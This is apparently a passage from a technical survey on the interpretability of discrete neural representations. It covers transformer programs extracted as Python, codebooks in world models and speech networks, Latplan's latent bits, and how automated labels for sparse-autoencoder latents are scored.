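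Transformers seem to organise their activations into states on some tasks but not others. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) trained transformers on three languages and tested whether a linear classifier could recover the correct machine's state from their activations. For two languages, the transformers were always right and their activations separated the states cleanly. For the third, the best transformer was right on 98.3% of symbols, but its activations mixed the states together, so it was not running the state machine despite its high accuracy. van Rossem and Saxe looked for merging states in a transformer that learned modular subtraction. They found no clear pattern in its hidden layer, although its attention patterns did merge during training.

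The evidence is more positive for transformers that write out their intermediate steps. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports sets of late-layer neurons that identified each state with nearly 100% accuracy, and interprets them as an implicit state machine. Writing out the steps lets a transformer read its own earlier output, much as a recurrent network reads its own hidden state, which may be why a state machine is easier to find in these transformers. However, the tasks had known states, so the researchers could check each set of neurons against one of them.

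## Programs extracted from transformers

A program can store several facts in separate variables, whereas a state machine has to encode them all in one state. Separate variables are closer to how a transformer's components pass information to one another. The Python code that Friedman and colleagues extract from their restricted transformers has perfect output fidelity by design, so only its human readability is in question.

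### How a Transformer Program works

A Transformer Program keeps a separate block of numbers for each named variable, so pieces of information can't overlap as they do in an ordinary residual stream. A variable with four possible values has a block of four numbers, and (0, 0, 1, 0) means the variable has the third value. Each component writes its result to a new block and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

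An attention head in this design reads three variables, the query, the key and the value. It takes the query from the current token, finds another token whose key matches it, and copies the value from that token. Training selects the three variables and a rule that pairs each possible query with exactly one key. The head uses the closest token if several match, and the first token in the sequence if none do. Because the head copies from one token instead of averaging over many, its output is another variable with a limited set of values.

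Some heads count the matching tokens instead of copying from one. Each MLP block reads two variables and outputs one, so a lookup table describes it completely. With eight values per variable, the table has 64 entries. Finally, a classifier scores every possible answer by adding up real-valued weights attached to the variables, and outputs the answer with the highest score. The weights are stored in a separate file from the Python code.

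During training, each choice is a soft mixture of the options that gradually hardens. The method, Gumbel-softmax, gives option i the weight

y_i = exp((z_i + g_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp((z_j + g_j) / τ)

where z_i is the option's learned score, g_i is random noise that makes training try different options, and τ is the temperature. Ignoring the noise, two options with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 0.58 and 0.42 at a temperature of 3, where training starts. At 0.01, where it ends, the weights are practically 1 and 0. The researchers then keep only the top option for each choice. They write every head as a Python function with an "if" branch for each query, and merge branches that lead to the same key.

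### A program that a person can follow

The smallest example solves a simple in-context learning task, where the answer depends on a pattern in the input. The input alternates between letters and numbers and ends with a letter. If that letter appeared earlier, the correct answer is the number that followed it, so "b3c4a3c" should give 4.

The program has two layers with one attention head each. In the first layer, the head copies the previous token:

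| Position | Token | Copied token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | start marker |
| 2 | 3 | b |
| 3 | c | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | c |
| 5 | a | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | a |
| 7 | c | 3 |

The head in the second layer matches the current token against the copied tokens. At position 7 the current token is c, and only position 4 has a copied c, so the head returns the token at position 4, which is also 4. If the letter is new, nothing matches and the head defaults to the start marker, which the classifier can translate into "unknown".

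The learned program answered every test example correctly, and its code is clear enough for a reader to check its oddities. The copying rule has a branch for each position, and the branch for position 9 refers to position 0 instead of position 8. This apparent bug is harmless because the second layer needs copied letters only at positions that hold numbers, and position 9 always holds a letter.

### Programs made of heuristics

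Friedman and colleagues also trained programs on seven algorithmic tasks, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. On five of the tasks, the best program got more than 99% of output tokens right. They examined a program that sorts up to eight tokens. It has two layers with four heads each and converts to about 300 lines of Python, not counting the classifier's weights.

The extracted program sorts by adding up many rough cues, which is not how a person would write a sorting program. For example, one head looks for a 1 in the input when the program is filling output positions 1 and 2, and for a 4 when it is filling positions 3 to 6. Finding the value raises the score for outputting it at that position. This is a reasonable heuristic, since small values usually come first in a sorted list, but it doesn't determine where any value belongs.

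A more natural and standard way to sort is to count how many values are smaller than each token. But "smaller than" is hard to express when a rule pairs each query with only one key, a restriction that keeps the rules short. In experiments, allowing several keys per query produced programs that performed about as well but were harder to understand.

Training is another obstacle because it can fail to find a readable program even when one exists. A person can reverse a sequence of any length with three short statements: find the length, subtract each position from it, and copy the token from the resulting position. The restricted transformer can represent this solution, but the researchers' best learned program for reversal has 713 lines even after automatic simplification. When they repeated the task with 16 symbols and sequences of up to 16 tokens, a small two-layer program trained from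 random weights got about 24% of tokens right. When they set the attention rules and the choice of variables by hand and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9%.

Friedman and colleagues question whether programs are easier to understand than ordinary transformers when the tasks are complex, and call some of their learned programs "complicated and non-intuitive". They suggest reading a large program as a collection of features that each make sense, rather than as a single algorithm. One of their programs, which labels names in news articles, outperformed a standard transformer, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1 against 70.5. One of the program's attention heads copies a variable called Var3 from the preceding word. The classifier favours the label "location" if the copied value is V03, a group of words that includes "at" and "In". This rule is easy to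 follow, although V03 also includes "Saturday" and "match".

### Finding errors in the code

Readable code should help people find mistakes that testing misses. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke checked this in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* by training 2,160 Transformer Programs on nine algorithmic tasks. They counted an answer as correct only if every token was right. This lowered the best score for ranking symbols by frequency from 82.89% of tokens to 16.45% of complete answers, and the best score for addition from 75.12% to 2.73%.

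The clearest case is a histogram program, which replaces each symbol with the number of times it occurs. The input 1, 5, 1, 2 should give 2, 1, 2, 1. The program answered every sampled test sequence correctly, but a tool that searches systematically for errors found that, given seven copies of the symbol 4, it returns 6 at every position instead of 7. The training data allowed both that symbol and that length.

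The code shows that the relevant head correctly counts seven matches, but the classifier doesn't have 7 among its possible answers. It takes those answers from the column headings of its weights file, which run from 1 to 6 because no training example needed a 7. Without the code, someone might reasonably have guessed that the network couldn't count to seven.

The missing label explains only some of the errors. Lee and colleagues ran a second histogram model with the same design on all 335,922 possible inputs, and it failed on 42. Six of these required the answer 7, but the other 36 contained a symbol that occurred six times, and 6 was an available label. A test of 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random from the full set would miss all 42 about 78% of the time. After the researchers added training examples with larger counts, all five retrained models answered every possible input correctly.

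The code was less helpful for ranking symbols by frequency. Lee and colleagues examined two programs, one from the original training and one trained on more data with more tied counts. The programs have 2,145 and 2,022 lines, and each has 96 attention heads and MLP blocks. Both get second place wrong for the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, where the correct ranking is 4, 3, 1. The original program returns 4, 4, 1, and the retrained one returns 4, 1, 1.

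The researchers traced each error to a head that counts correctly. The head counts four 4s in the original program and two 3s in the retrained one. The classifier multiplies the count by a weight for each possible answer and adds the result to that answer's score.

| Contribution to the score for second place | Original: 3 (correct) | Original: 4 (given) | Retrained: 3 (correct) | Retrained: 1 (given) |
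|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 | 17.165 | 11.629 |
| This head's count | −8.584 | −1.445 | −8.129 | 2.142 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 | 9.036 | 13.771 |

In both programs, without this contribution, the correct answer would have scored higher than the one given. But the classifier adds up many contributions, and another large one might be equally responsible for the error. The count may also feed into later lookup tables, so removing the whole head could have a different effect from deleting one row of this sum. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they explained particular errors and did not recover either program's method of ranking. They could read each component, but to recover the method they would have needed to follow how the 96 components combine.

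A correct program isn't necessarily readable. The researchers wrote a program for frequency ranking by hand, with only two layers. It collects each symbol's count and first position, then looks up the answer in a table whose size grows roughly as N^V, where N is the length of the sequence and V is the number of symbols. Although the method can be described in one sentence, the table for a length of 8 and six symbols has about 260,000 entries, too many for anyone to check by reading.

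### What the conversion loses

The Python code matches the transformer only after training has finished and each mixture has become a single choice. Before that, the soft model, which still uses mixtures, can behave very differently from the program extracted from it. After 71 of 500 rounds of training, one of Lee and colleagues' soft addition models got 90.50% of complete answers right, but the program extracted from the same weights got only 14.16% right.

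The two figures come from different scoring rules. The soft model had to predict both the answer's digits and the filler in any unused positions, while the extracted program had to get only the digits right. The program's test was easier, so the difference in scoring can't explain its lower score. The test examples may also have differed, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 76 percentage points.

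The likely cause is that the soft model relied on mixing options. If the run followed the usual schedule, the temperature was still about 1.3 at that point, and two options with scores of 2 and 1 would have weights of 0.68 and 0.32. Extraction keeps only the first option, even if later layers had learned to use both.

Training for longer makes the mixtures sharper but can also destroy the solution. By the end of the run, the model's accuracy had fallen to 56.12%. In the double-histogram task, the model must output, for each symbol, how many distinct symbols have the same count as that symbol. Five models that differed only in their random seed all scored above 99.89% in soft form, but their final scores were 32.01%, 77.28%, 92.10%, 96.90% and 100%.

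A high soft score is therefore weak evidence about the program that a person will read. This also applies to the retrained frequency-ranking model. Lee and colleagues report that it got 57.60% of complete answers right, up from 16.45%, but the new figure is a soft score, and the new test set contained more ties.

### Shorter programs

In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) make three changes to the original design. During training, they gradually replace Gumbel-softmax with a similar function that can give options a weight of exactly zero. In the attention heads, they blend the matching rule with a graded score, in proportions that depend on how uncertain the match is. They also add positional information to the counting heads.

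They compare the results with Transformer Programs that they trained themselves:

| Task | Original accuracy | Adaptive accuracy | Original lines | Adaptive lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double histogram | 66.78% | 91.81% | 586 | 513 |
| Frequency ranking | 76.44% | 80.80% | 1,334 | 894 |
| Sorting | 99.98% | 99.86% | 945 | 895 |
| Classifying questions by topic | 84.2% | 83.6% | 5,520 | 827 |

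The largest gain in accuracy is doubtful. Friedman and colleagues' own double-histogram program scored 98.40%, better than either figure in the table. The new comparison used fewer training examples, and Lee and colleagues' results show how much the score on this task depends on the random seed. Lee and colleagues also tested their own version of the adaptive design on frequency ranking. It predicted an average of 64.98% of tokens correctly over five runs, compared with 81.78% for the ordinary version, although their implementation may have differed from the original.

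The reductions in length are more consistent, but they are weak evidence of readability. Lai-Dang and colleagues count active rules and operations as "lines" and did not ask anyone to read the programs. In one example from the double-histogram task, a head in the original program has separate branches that make position 1 attend to position 2, position 2 to position 3, positions 4 and 5 to position 6, and so on. In the adaptive version, positions 0, 3 and 4 attend to position 7, and positions 1, 2 and 5 attend to position 6. The adaptive version is shorter, but a reader still can't tell why position 3 should attend to position 7.

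The code that Lai-Dang and colleagues print contains only matching rules, although the network was trained to blend these rules with graded scores. If the blending still affects the trained network, the code omits part of the network's computation and is shorter partly for that reason. The researchers acknowledge that complexity can still make the code hard to understand, and suggest adding summaries and visualisations.

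### Formulas instead of lookup tables

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi et al., 2026) develops Transformer Programs into the Discrete Transformer, which stores each variable as a single real number. Each attention head still copies from one token, but a lookup table can't describe the MLP blocks because their inputs are no longer limited to a few values. Zhang, Bi and colleagues therefore divide these blocks into small networks that each read two numbers and output one, which makes it easier to find a short formula for each one.

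The conversion into Python has three stages:

1. For each attention head, test whether it copies from a fixed distance back, or whether it selects the largest or smallest number in a recent window.
2. For each small network, record its inputs and outputs and search for a formula that fits them, a technique called symbolic regression.
3. Start from the final output and work backwards, replacing each variable with its rule or formula until only the original inputs remain.

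The stored values can therefore be continuous, while the choices of which variables to read and which token to copy are discrete. The conversion also lacks the guarantee of a Transformer Program, because a formula that fits the recorded data may fail on other data.

Zhang and colleagues tested the extracted programs on 24 tasks with whole-number outputs, using sequences of ten items. The programs scored 100% on 20 tasks, after rounding, and 98% or 99% on two more. They scored 67% on division by three and only 2% on a physics task about magnetism. Errors were small on five further tasks with continuous outputs, such as moving averages. The researchers had excluded tasks whose rules they couldn't write with their formula operators, so these results don't show how the method performs when no suitable formula exists.

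Their results also separate the code of the network from the algorithm that a reader wants. In one task, the output is 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The extracted program contains these steps, where V0 is the current bit, and V1 and V2 are two copies of the previous one:

V3 = 3.57 (V1 − 0.41)(V0 − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56 V3 + 0.17 V0 + 0.10 V2 + 0.07 V1

Hardly anyone could recognise the task from this. But multiplying it out gives roughly 0.99 V0 + 0.99 V1 − 2.00 V0·V1, and the researchers' software simplifies the unrounded version to

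y_t = x_t + x_{t−1} − 2 x_t x_{t−1}

which a reader can check by trying all four pairs of bits. The simplified formula leaves out the duplicate copy of the previous bit and the offsets of 0.41. It is a good description of what the network computes, while the longer code is closer to how the network computes it.

A long program can also reflect spare capacity in the network rather than a difficult task. A four-layer network trained to add the last two numbers yielded a 78-line program. When the researchers penalised large output weights during training, the same design yielded a 22-line program with almost no error. The extra lines came from components that repeated each other's work, such as several heads copying the same token.

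Networks that learn the same function can also give different programs. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the usual network computes x_{t−1} + max(0, x_t − x_{t−1}). When the researchers removed the small networks that do arithmetic, an attention head learned to select and copy the larger number. This extraction method distinguishes the two networks, which a method based only on outputs couldn't do.

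All of these systems have restrictions that ordinary transformers lack. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) instead studies small GPT-2-style transformers trained in the usual way on algorithmic and formal-language tasks. It converts them into programs similar to RASP, a language whose operations correspond to transformer components and on which Friedman and colleagues modelled their Python code. For transformers that also work on inputs longer than those in training, the paper reports that these programs are often short and readable. This is more direct evidence that an unrestricted transformer can learn a simple program, though one that has memorised its short training inputs may contain no short program.

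## Codes without a stable meaning

A reader of an extracted program can trace what each value of a variable does, because the program contains all the rules that use it, whereas a code in a codebook is only an index number and a vector. Many researchers have suggested that making a hidden state discrete also makes its units meaningful, since a network with a limited list of codes should reserve each one for something distinct. Tamkin and colleagues' codes for the states of a known state machine fit this idea, but that task already consisted of discrete states, unlike most of what networks process.

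### Codes in a world model

Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, tested the idea on IRIS, an agent that learns to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. IRIS represents each image as several codes from a list of 512. A decoder rebuilds the image from these codes, and a transformer predicts the next codes. They used Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, as the environment. Its images contain recognisable things such as grass and water, so codes that stand for objects should be easy to spot.

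The researchers used Grad-CAM, a technique that uses gradients to estimate how much each region of an image matters to a chosen part of a network. They masked every code except one, made a heatmap for that code, and cropped the image to the regions where the heatmap was strongest. They then used ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on photographs, to turn each crop into a vector. A code's consistency score was the average cosine similarity between its crops' vectors and the mean of those vectors. They used randomly chosen crops as a baseline.

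The agent played 714 episodes, a total of 127,434 steps. The researchers discarded the 90 per cent of heatmaps that were zero everywhere. The remaining 205,231 covered 477 of the 512 codes. For most codes, the crops were hardly more alike than random ones. A few codes had a clear subject, such as code 46, which picked out the numbers in the player's inventory. The researchers also plotted the ten most consistent codes that had at least 500 crops. Only a handful formed tight clusters, and some formed several separate clusters.

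Eaton and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards IRIS for rebuilding the whole image from all its codes together and does not require one code per object. Suppose a game has four possible pictures, each with or without a cow and with or without water, and the network has two on-off codes.

| Picture | Readable pair: cow, water | Unreadable pair: exactly one of the two, water |
|---|---|---|
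| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Cow only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Water only | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Each pair gives all four pictures different codes, so a decoder can rebuild them equally well from either pair. The encoder is also deep enough that every vector it produces depends on the entire image, so a code need not describe any particular place in it. Consistent with this account, *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models* (2025), which studies image generators, searches for the combination of codebook entries that best represents a concept, not for a single entry.

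However, the measurements have several weaknesses. The results come from a tenth of the heatmaps. An empty heatmap may be an artifact of Grad-CAM, which normally keeps only positive contributions and so would produce an empty map for a code with purely negative ones. The researchers also apply Grad-CAM to the decoder's inputs but interpret the heatmaps as showing the regions that led to a code's selection. The encoder's output determines the code before the decoder runs, so the heatmaps may instead show where the code affects the rebuilt image.

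The similarity score is also a doubtful measure of meaning. ResNet-50 learned from photographs, and it may give similar vectors to most small pieces of blocky game graphics. Even a consistent code would then barely beat the random baseline. A code for darkness or danger could also have crops that look nothing alike. The score is biased upward for rare codes, because each crop is compared with a mean that includes it. Two crops with perpendicular vectors would each have a similarity of 0.71 to their mean, while a hundred mutually perpendicular ones would each have a similarity of only 0.10.

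Despite these weaknesses, the study probably provides a counterexample to the claim that quantization always produces meaningful units. Its experiment with one agent in one game is too narrow to support the conclusion that quantization alone can't make such models interpretable. The codes that Garg and colleagues fitted to language models were more selective, distinguishing between classes such as positive and negative reviews in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. But a code that appears mostly in positive reviews could stand for praise, a genre or a popular actor.

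### Planning with unnamed bits

A computer program can use a representation effectively even if none of its units has an evident meaning. Latplan, the planning system in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, learns from unlabelled pairs of images that show a puzzle before and after a move. One network turns each image into bits, and others learn which bits each action requires and which it changes. An ordinary planning program then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting image to the goal. For one 15-tile sliding puzzle, the planner found an optimal plan of 14 steps.

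The learned rules for this puzzle refer to 200 bits, named z0 to z199. Among other conditions, action a1 requires z36 to be true and z16 to be false, and it makes z60 true and z87 false. Someone who knows the planning language could check by hand whether a1 is allowed in a given state, but could not tell whether z36 concerned a tile, a position or neither. In *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder*, Asai and Kajino (2019) acknowledge that the meaning of each state in a Latplan plan is unclear to a human observer.

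The decoder turns the bits for each step of the plan back into an image, so people can read the plan as a series of pictures of the puzzle. The researchers also check plans from these pictures, using a program written for each puzzle, because they have no way to check the bits directly. People can read a whole state this way, but not the bits or the rules that connect them. If Latplan failed to solve a solvable puzzle, the pictures wouldn't show which rule was wrong.

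### Unstable symbols

A bit can't have a fixed meaning if its value changes while the image stays the same. Asai and Kajino found that some of Latplan's bits flipped at random between identical or nearly identical images. The encoder gives each bit a probability of being true and then draws a value. If the probability is close to one half, the value may differ between draws, and slight noise in the image can also change it.

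These flips can leave the decoded image almost unchanged because the network has more bits than it needs. If the decoder ignores ten bits and they vary freely, one position can appear as 1,024 different states. The planner treats these as different positions and may search the same one repeatedly. It may also miss a solution if one learned action leads to one version of a position and the next applies only to another version.

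The usual training loss encourages this randomness. It includes the penalty

Σ (1 − H(qₙ))

where qₙ is the probability that bit n is true and H is its entropy in bits. A bit that is true half the time costs nothing, while one that is true 99% of the time costs 0.92. For a bit that helps to rebuild the image, the cost may be worth paying, but an unused bit does best by staying random. Asai and Kajino discovered that Latplan's original code used a slightly different loss, which happened to suppress some of the randomness, and they consider this essential to its early success.

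The zero-suppressed autoencoder adds a penalty that pushes unused bits towards false. In the reported experiments, this made the bits more stable, reduced the number in use and helped Latplan solve more problems. A smaller vector would also remove spare bits, but the autoencoder can't rebuild the images if the vector is too small. Measuring output accuracy doesn't detect unstable bits, since the original autoencoder had them and still rebuilt images almost perfectly.

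Other discrete representations need similar checks. *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* (2026) adds slight noise to speech and measures how much the sequence of codes changes. But a code can pass such a test without having a meaning. The unreadable pair in the cow-and-water example is stable, because each picture always receives the same codes.

### Speech codes and phonemes

Speech offers a clearer test because linguists already have a finite set of units to compare codes with. These are phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words such as "beg" and "bag". Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language*, compared codes and phonemes in two kinds of network. One learned to rebuild speech recordings, and the other learned to match spoken captions to images. The researchers varied the codebook from 32 to 1,024 codes and used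 four measures:

| Measure | What a high score means | Best codebook size, caption network | Best codebook size, rebuilding network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | A simple classifier can tell the phoneme from the code | Usually large | Little difference |
| Normalized mutual information (NMI) | Codes and phonemes share much of their information | Usually large | Little difference |
| Representational similarity (RSA) | Recordings with similar phonemes have similar codes | Varies by layer | Small |
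| ABX | Two recordings of "beg" have more similar codes than "beg" and "bag" | Small, but the effect is weak | Small |

For the rebuilding network, a classifier showed hardly any difference between the largest codebook and the smaller ones, but on ABX the largest codebook scored about as well as an untrained network. Someone who looked only at ABX might conclude that its codes had nothing to do with phonemes.

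Suppose codes 8 and 9 both stand for the vowel in "beg". Two recordings of "beg" might give the codes 3, 8, 5 and 3, 9, 5, while "bag" gives 3, 6, 5. A classifier can learn that 8 and 9 stand for the same vowel. But ABX counts the codes that differ, so the distance between the two recordings of "beg" is the same as the distance between "beg" and "bag". A smaller codebook that merged 8 and 9 would pass the test. RSA also counts differing codes, and its score falls when codes carry extra information, such as who is speaking.

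Even two measures based on the same quantity can disagree. The formula for NMI is

NMI = 2 I(X; Y) / (H(X) + H(Y))

where I is the information that codes X and phonemes Y share, and H is entropy. If four equally common phonemes each have one code, NMI is 2 × 2 / (2 + 2) = 1. If each phoneme has four equally common codes of its own, NMI falls to 2 × 2 / (4 + 2) = 0.67, though every code still identifies its phoneme with certainty. Another common measure, phone-normalized mutual information, divides only by the phonemes' entropy and would be 1 in both cases. *Probing the phon* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) describes its use in an earlier analysis of speech codes.

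Higy and colleagues' best scores were about 0.3 for RSA and slightly above 0.25 for NMI. They describe the match as "moderate at best" and warn that the codes are not exact equivalents of linguists' units. Labrak et al. (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*, are more positive. They clustered the hidden states of WavLM, a pretrained speech network, and found that with 250 clusters each phoneme had a more specific set of codes. In the example above, having several codes per phoneme would lower NMI, but a reader could still look up what each code stands for.

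Researchers can also use phoneme labels to make codes match phonemes. *Phone-purity Guided Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) adds these labels to the clustering, where they pull each code towards the average of its most common phoneme. This may produce more readable codes, but they are not evidence that discreteness alone leads a network to represent phonemes.

### What identifiability guarantees

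Two training runs may produce different codes, so a code's apparent meaning could be an accident of one run. Identifiability theorems give conditions that rule this out. They assume that certain hidden variables generated the data. Under that assumption, any model of the right kind that reproduces the data's distribution must contain those variables, up to a stated ambiguity.

For discrete variables, the ambiguity can be limited to their order. Suppose that three skills (fractions, decimals and geometry) determine which questions students answer correctly. A model that is identifiable up to permutation will recover all three, but one training run may store fractions in the first variable while another stores it in the third. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) describes this as learning the true latent vector without learning its indices.

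Continuous variables usually leave more ambiguity than discrete ones. In *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) explain that continuous variables can typically be stretched or reshaped as well as reordered. If a variable x fits the data, x³ may fit equally well once the rest of the model adjusts, so a value such as 0.5 has no fixed meaning. They prove that the discrete variables in their model can be recovered up to permutation alone, except for a negligible set of parameter values. *Deep Discrete Encoders* (2025) extends this kind of result to several layers of discrete variables.

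This is an advantage of discreteness, but the theorems need strong assumptions. Zhang and colleagues assume, for example, that the observations are independent once the hidden variables are known, and that a sparse network links the hidden variables to the observations. Without restrictions on how the variables produce the data, both pairs of codes in the cow-and-water example would remain possible. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) also needs an extra assumption to recover several discrete variables individually. The theorems therefore don't automatically apply to a codebook like the one in IRIS. They also concern the process that generated the data, so they don't establish that a representation is faithful to a particular network's computation.

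Even when all the assumptions hold, the recovered variables have no names. Someone has to name each variable by looking at what depends on it, for example by noticing that the questions that depend on the third variable all involve fractions. Zhang and colleagues' sparse links help, because they show which observations each variable affects. The name can be wrong even if the variable is recovered exactly.

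### Symbols from a frozen video network

Liu, who fitted eight codes to a frozen video encoder, reports statistically significant differences between the codes for different actions. But the same code dominated all five actions, as these approximate frequencies show:

| Action | Code 5 | Code 4 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archery | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Bowling | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Kite flying | 90% | 10% | 0% |
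| High jump | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Marching | 70% | 20% | 10% |

The study had about ten videos per action, and its method gives each video one representative code, so 10% probably means a single video. A difference of one video in ten can't produce the reported p-value of 0.00012 for archery against bowling. Liu acknowledges that the tests treated parts of the same video as independent observations. A standard test with ten videos per action reproduces the published value if it counts each video 16 times, once per sampled frame. If it counts each video once, the difference could easily be due to chance.

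The published figures for shared information, given as 0.036 to 0.117 bits, also seem to be in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), because the frequencies in the table give 0.052 to 0.169 bits. Liu compares the figures with a maximum of 3 bits, but codes can share at most 1 bit with a choice between two equally common actions. The codes may therefore be more informative than Liu suggests, though each comparison still relies on only one to three videos.

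The codes are also hard to interpret because archery took place outdoors and bowling indoors, so a difference between their codes might reflect the scene instead of the action. Every video received the same code in 20 repeated runs, but Liu points out that this was certain because nothing in the system was random. Testing slightly altered videos would have been more informative.

Liu suggests that code 5 dominates because the encoder has learned what the actions have in common, such as gravity and the way bodies move. It may also dominate because eight codes are too few, which Liu plans to test with a larger codebook. For now, a reader who sees code 5 learns almost nothing about which action is in the video.

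### Agreement between encoder and decoder

A code can also mean different things to two parts of the same network. Hayashi (2026), in *Lost and Found in Translation*, studies this in variational autoencoders, whose latent values are continuous but which researchers often divide into clusters and treat as codes. Hayashi gives each latent point two labels. The encoder's label is the cluster that the point most probably belongs to. The decoder's label is the cluster whose typical output most resembles the output for that point. Codebook agreement is the share of points for which the two labels match:

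A = Prob{c_enc(Z) = c_dec(Z)}

Statistics about how often each code occurs can't replace this measure of agreement. Suppose an encoder uses codes 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and the decoder treats them as 2, 3 and 1. The decoder's codes are also equally frequent, and mutual information is as high as possible because each label perfectly predicts the other, but agreement is zero. Liu's study reports that five of eight codes were in use as a sign of a healthy codebook, but usage counts can't detect such a mismatch.

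On a small dataset of handwritten digits, all ten codes were active on both sides, but agreement averaged only 0.746. Agreement can also depend heavily on which points the researcher tests. On a simple two-cluster dataset, it was 0.994 at the centre of each input's latent distribution but 0.522 for points drawn from the whole distribution. It also depends on the choice of clusters, and Hayashi warns that an agreement score means almost nothing without the rules that produced the labels. Hayashi derives a limit on disagreement from the autoencoder's training objective, but in a test on larger digit images the limit was about 160 times the quantity it constrained.

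The encoder and decoder of a VQ-VAE with ten codes agreed on all 10,000 test images of digits. Hayashi's theory predicts this result because the decoder in a VQ-VAE receives the chosen code itself. Hayashi uses the word "semantics" only for this match between encoder and decoder and explicitly excludes meaning that a person could interpret. The score would be the same whether each code stood for one digit or for an arbitrary mixture of several.

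## How latent units are labelled and how labels are scored

Labelling a unit means examining the inputs that activate it and proposing what it stands for. A sparse autoencoder can have more than 100,000 latents, so researchers usually use language models to propose the labels and check them.

### The automated procedure

The standard method comes from Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and has three stages:

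1. Run the network on a large body of text (10 million tokens in their study) and record where each unit is active.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, 40 short passages in which the unit was active, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. Ask it to describe what the passages have in common.
3. Give this description to a language model acting as scorer, along with 100 passages that activate the unit and 100 that don't. Ask it which are which.

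Labels can be scored in several ways. In detection, the scorer uses the label to decide whether a whole passage activates the unit. In fuzzing, it decides whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the unit. In simulation, an older test, it predicts how strongly the unit activates at every token, which costs at least five times as much. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

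The label also depends on which passages the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the strongest activations are concise and specific but often fail on weaker activations, while labels based on a sample from the whole range can be too vague. A strictly discrete code has no activation strengths, so this problem wouldn't arise. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a variant in which the explainer sees 10 passages that activate the latent and 10 that don't. When they used existing labels to compare the outputs of different models, they first relabelled the 200 most important latents because some labels were bad.

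### A worked detection score

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines the detection score of unit i as

DS_i = (1/|C_i|) Σ 1{ŷ_i(c) = y_i(c)}

where C_i is the set of test passages, y_i(c) is 1 if the unit is active anywhere in passage c and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_i(c) is the scorer's guess. The score is simply the share of passages that the scorer gets right.

Suppose a unit fires on the word "bill" only when it means a proposed law. One explainer labels it "the word 'bill'", which is too broad, and another labels it "a bill before a legislature", which is correct. The scorer tests each label on 100 passages that activate the unit and 100 that don't. The inactive passages are either random or close negatives, which resemble the active passages. Here, the close negatives mention restaurant bills and people called Bill.

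| Label | Active passages accepted | Random inactive passages accepted | Close negatives accepted | Score with random passages | Score with close negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The word 'bill'" | 95 | 0 | 90 | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| "A bill before a legislature" | 90 | 0 | 10 | 95% | 90% |

With random passages, the wrong label gets the higher score because a random sample rarely includes a counterexample. If 10 of every 100,000 passages mention a proposed law and 40 mention another kind of bill, a sample of 100 inactive passages has only about a 4% chance of including one of those 40. Yet across all 100,000 passages, the broad label would match 50, and only 10 of those matches would be correct.

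The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. An ordinary test can catch the narrow label because some of the passages that activate the unit contain "won't", but it will probably miss the broad one.

### Close negatives and shortcuts

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for sentences that are similar to those that activate a unit but leave it inactive. A label that wrongly accepts these sentences is too broad, however well it does on random text. They report that these sentences expose biases in existing labelling methods, which tend to produce labels that are too broad and to overlook units with several meanings. They also propose labels made of separate components, which a language model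 can revise one step at a time. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) goes further by replacing free-form sentences with a structured language, since ordinary prose is often too ambiguous to state exactly when a unit fires.

Another source of close negatives is passages that activate units with similar decoder vectors, which EleutherAI tried. A language model can also write close negatives. For example, if a unit seems to respond to recorded evidence, the model can write sentences about music videos to test whether the word "video" alone activates the unit.

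Close negatives matter most for ambitious labels. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* concludes that latents which seem to represent reasoning may only track simpler patterns that accompany it. But a label that fails on close negatives isn't always bad. If the unit itself fires on some restaurant bills and not others, no short label will separate the two.

A test can also be easy for reasons unrelated to the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled units. Most of the active passages were cut so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models given the label.

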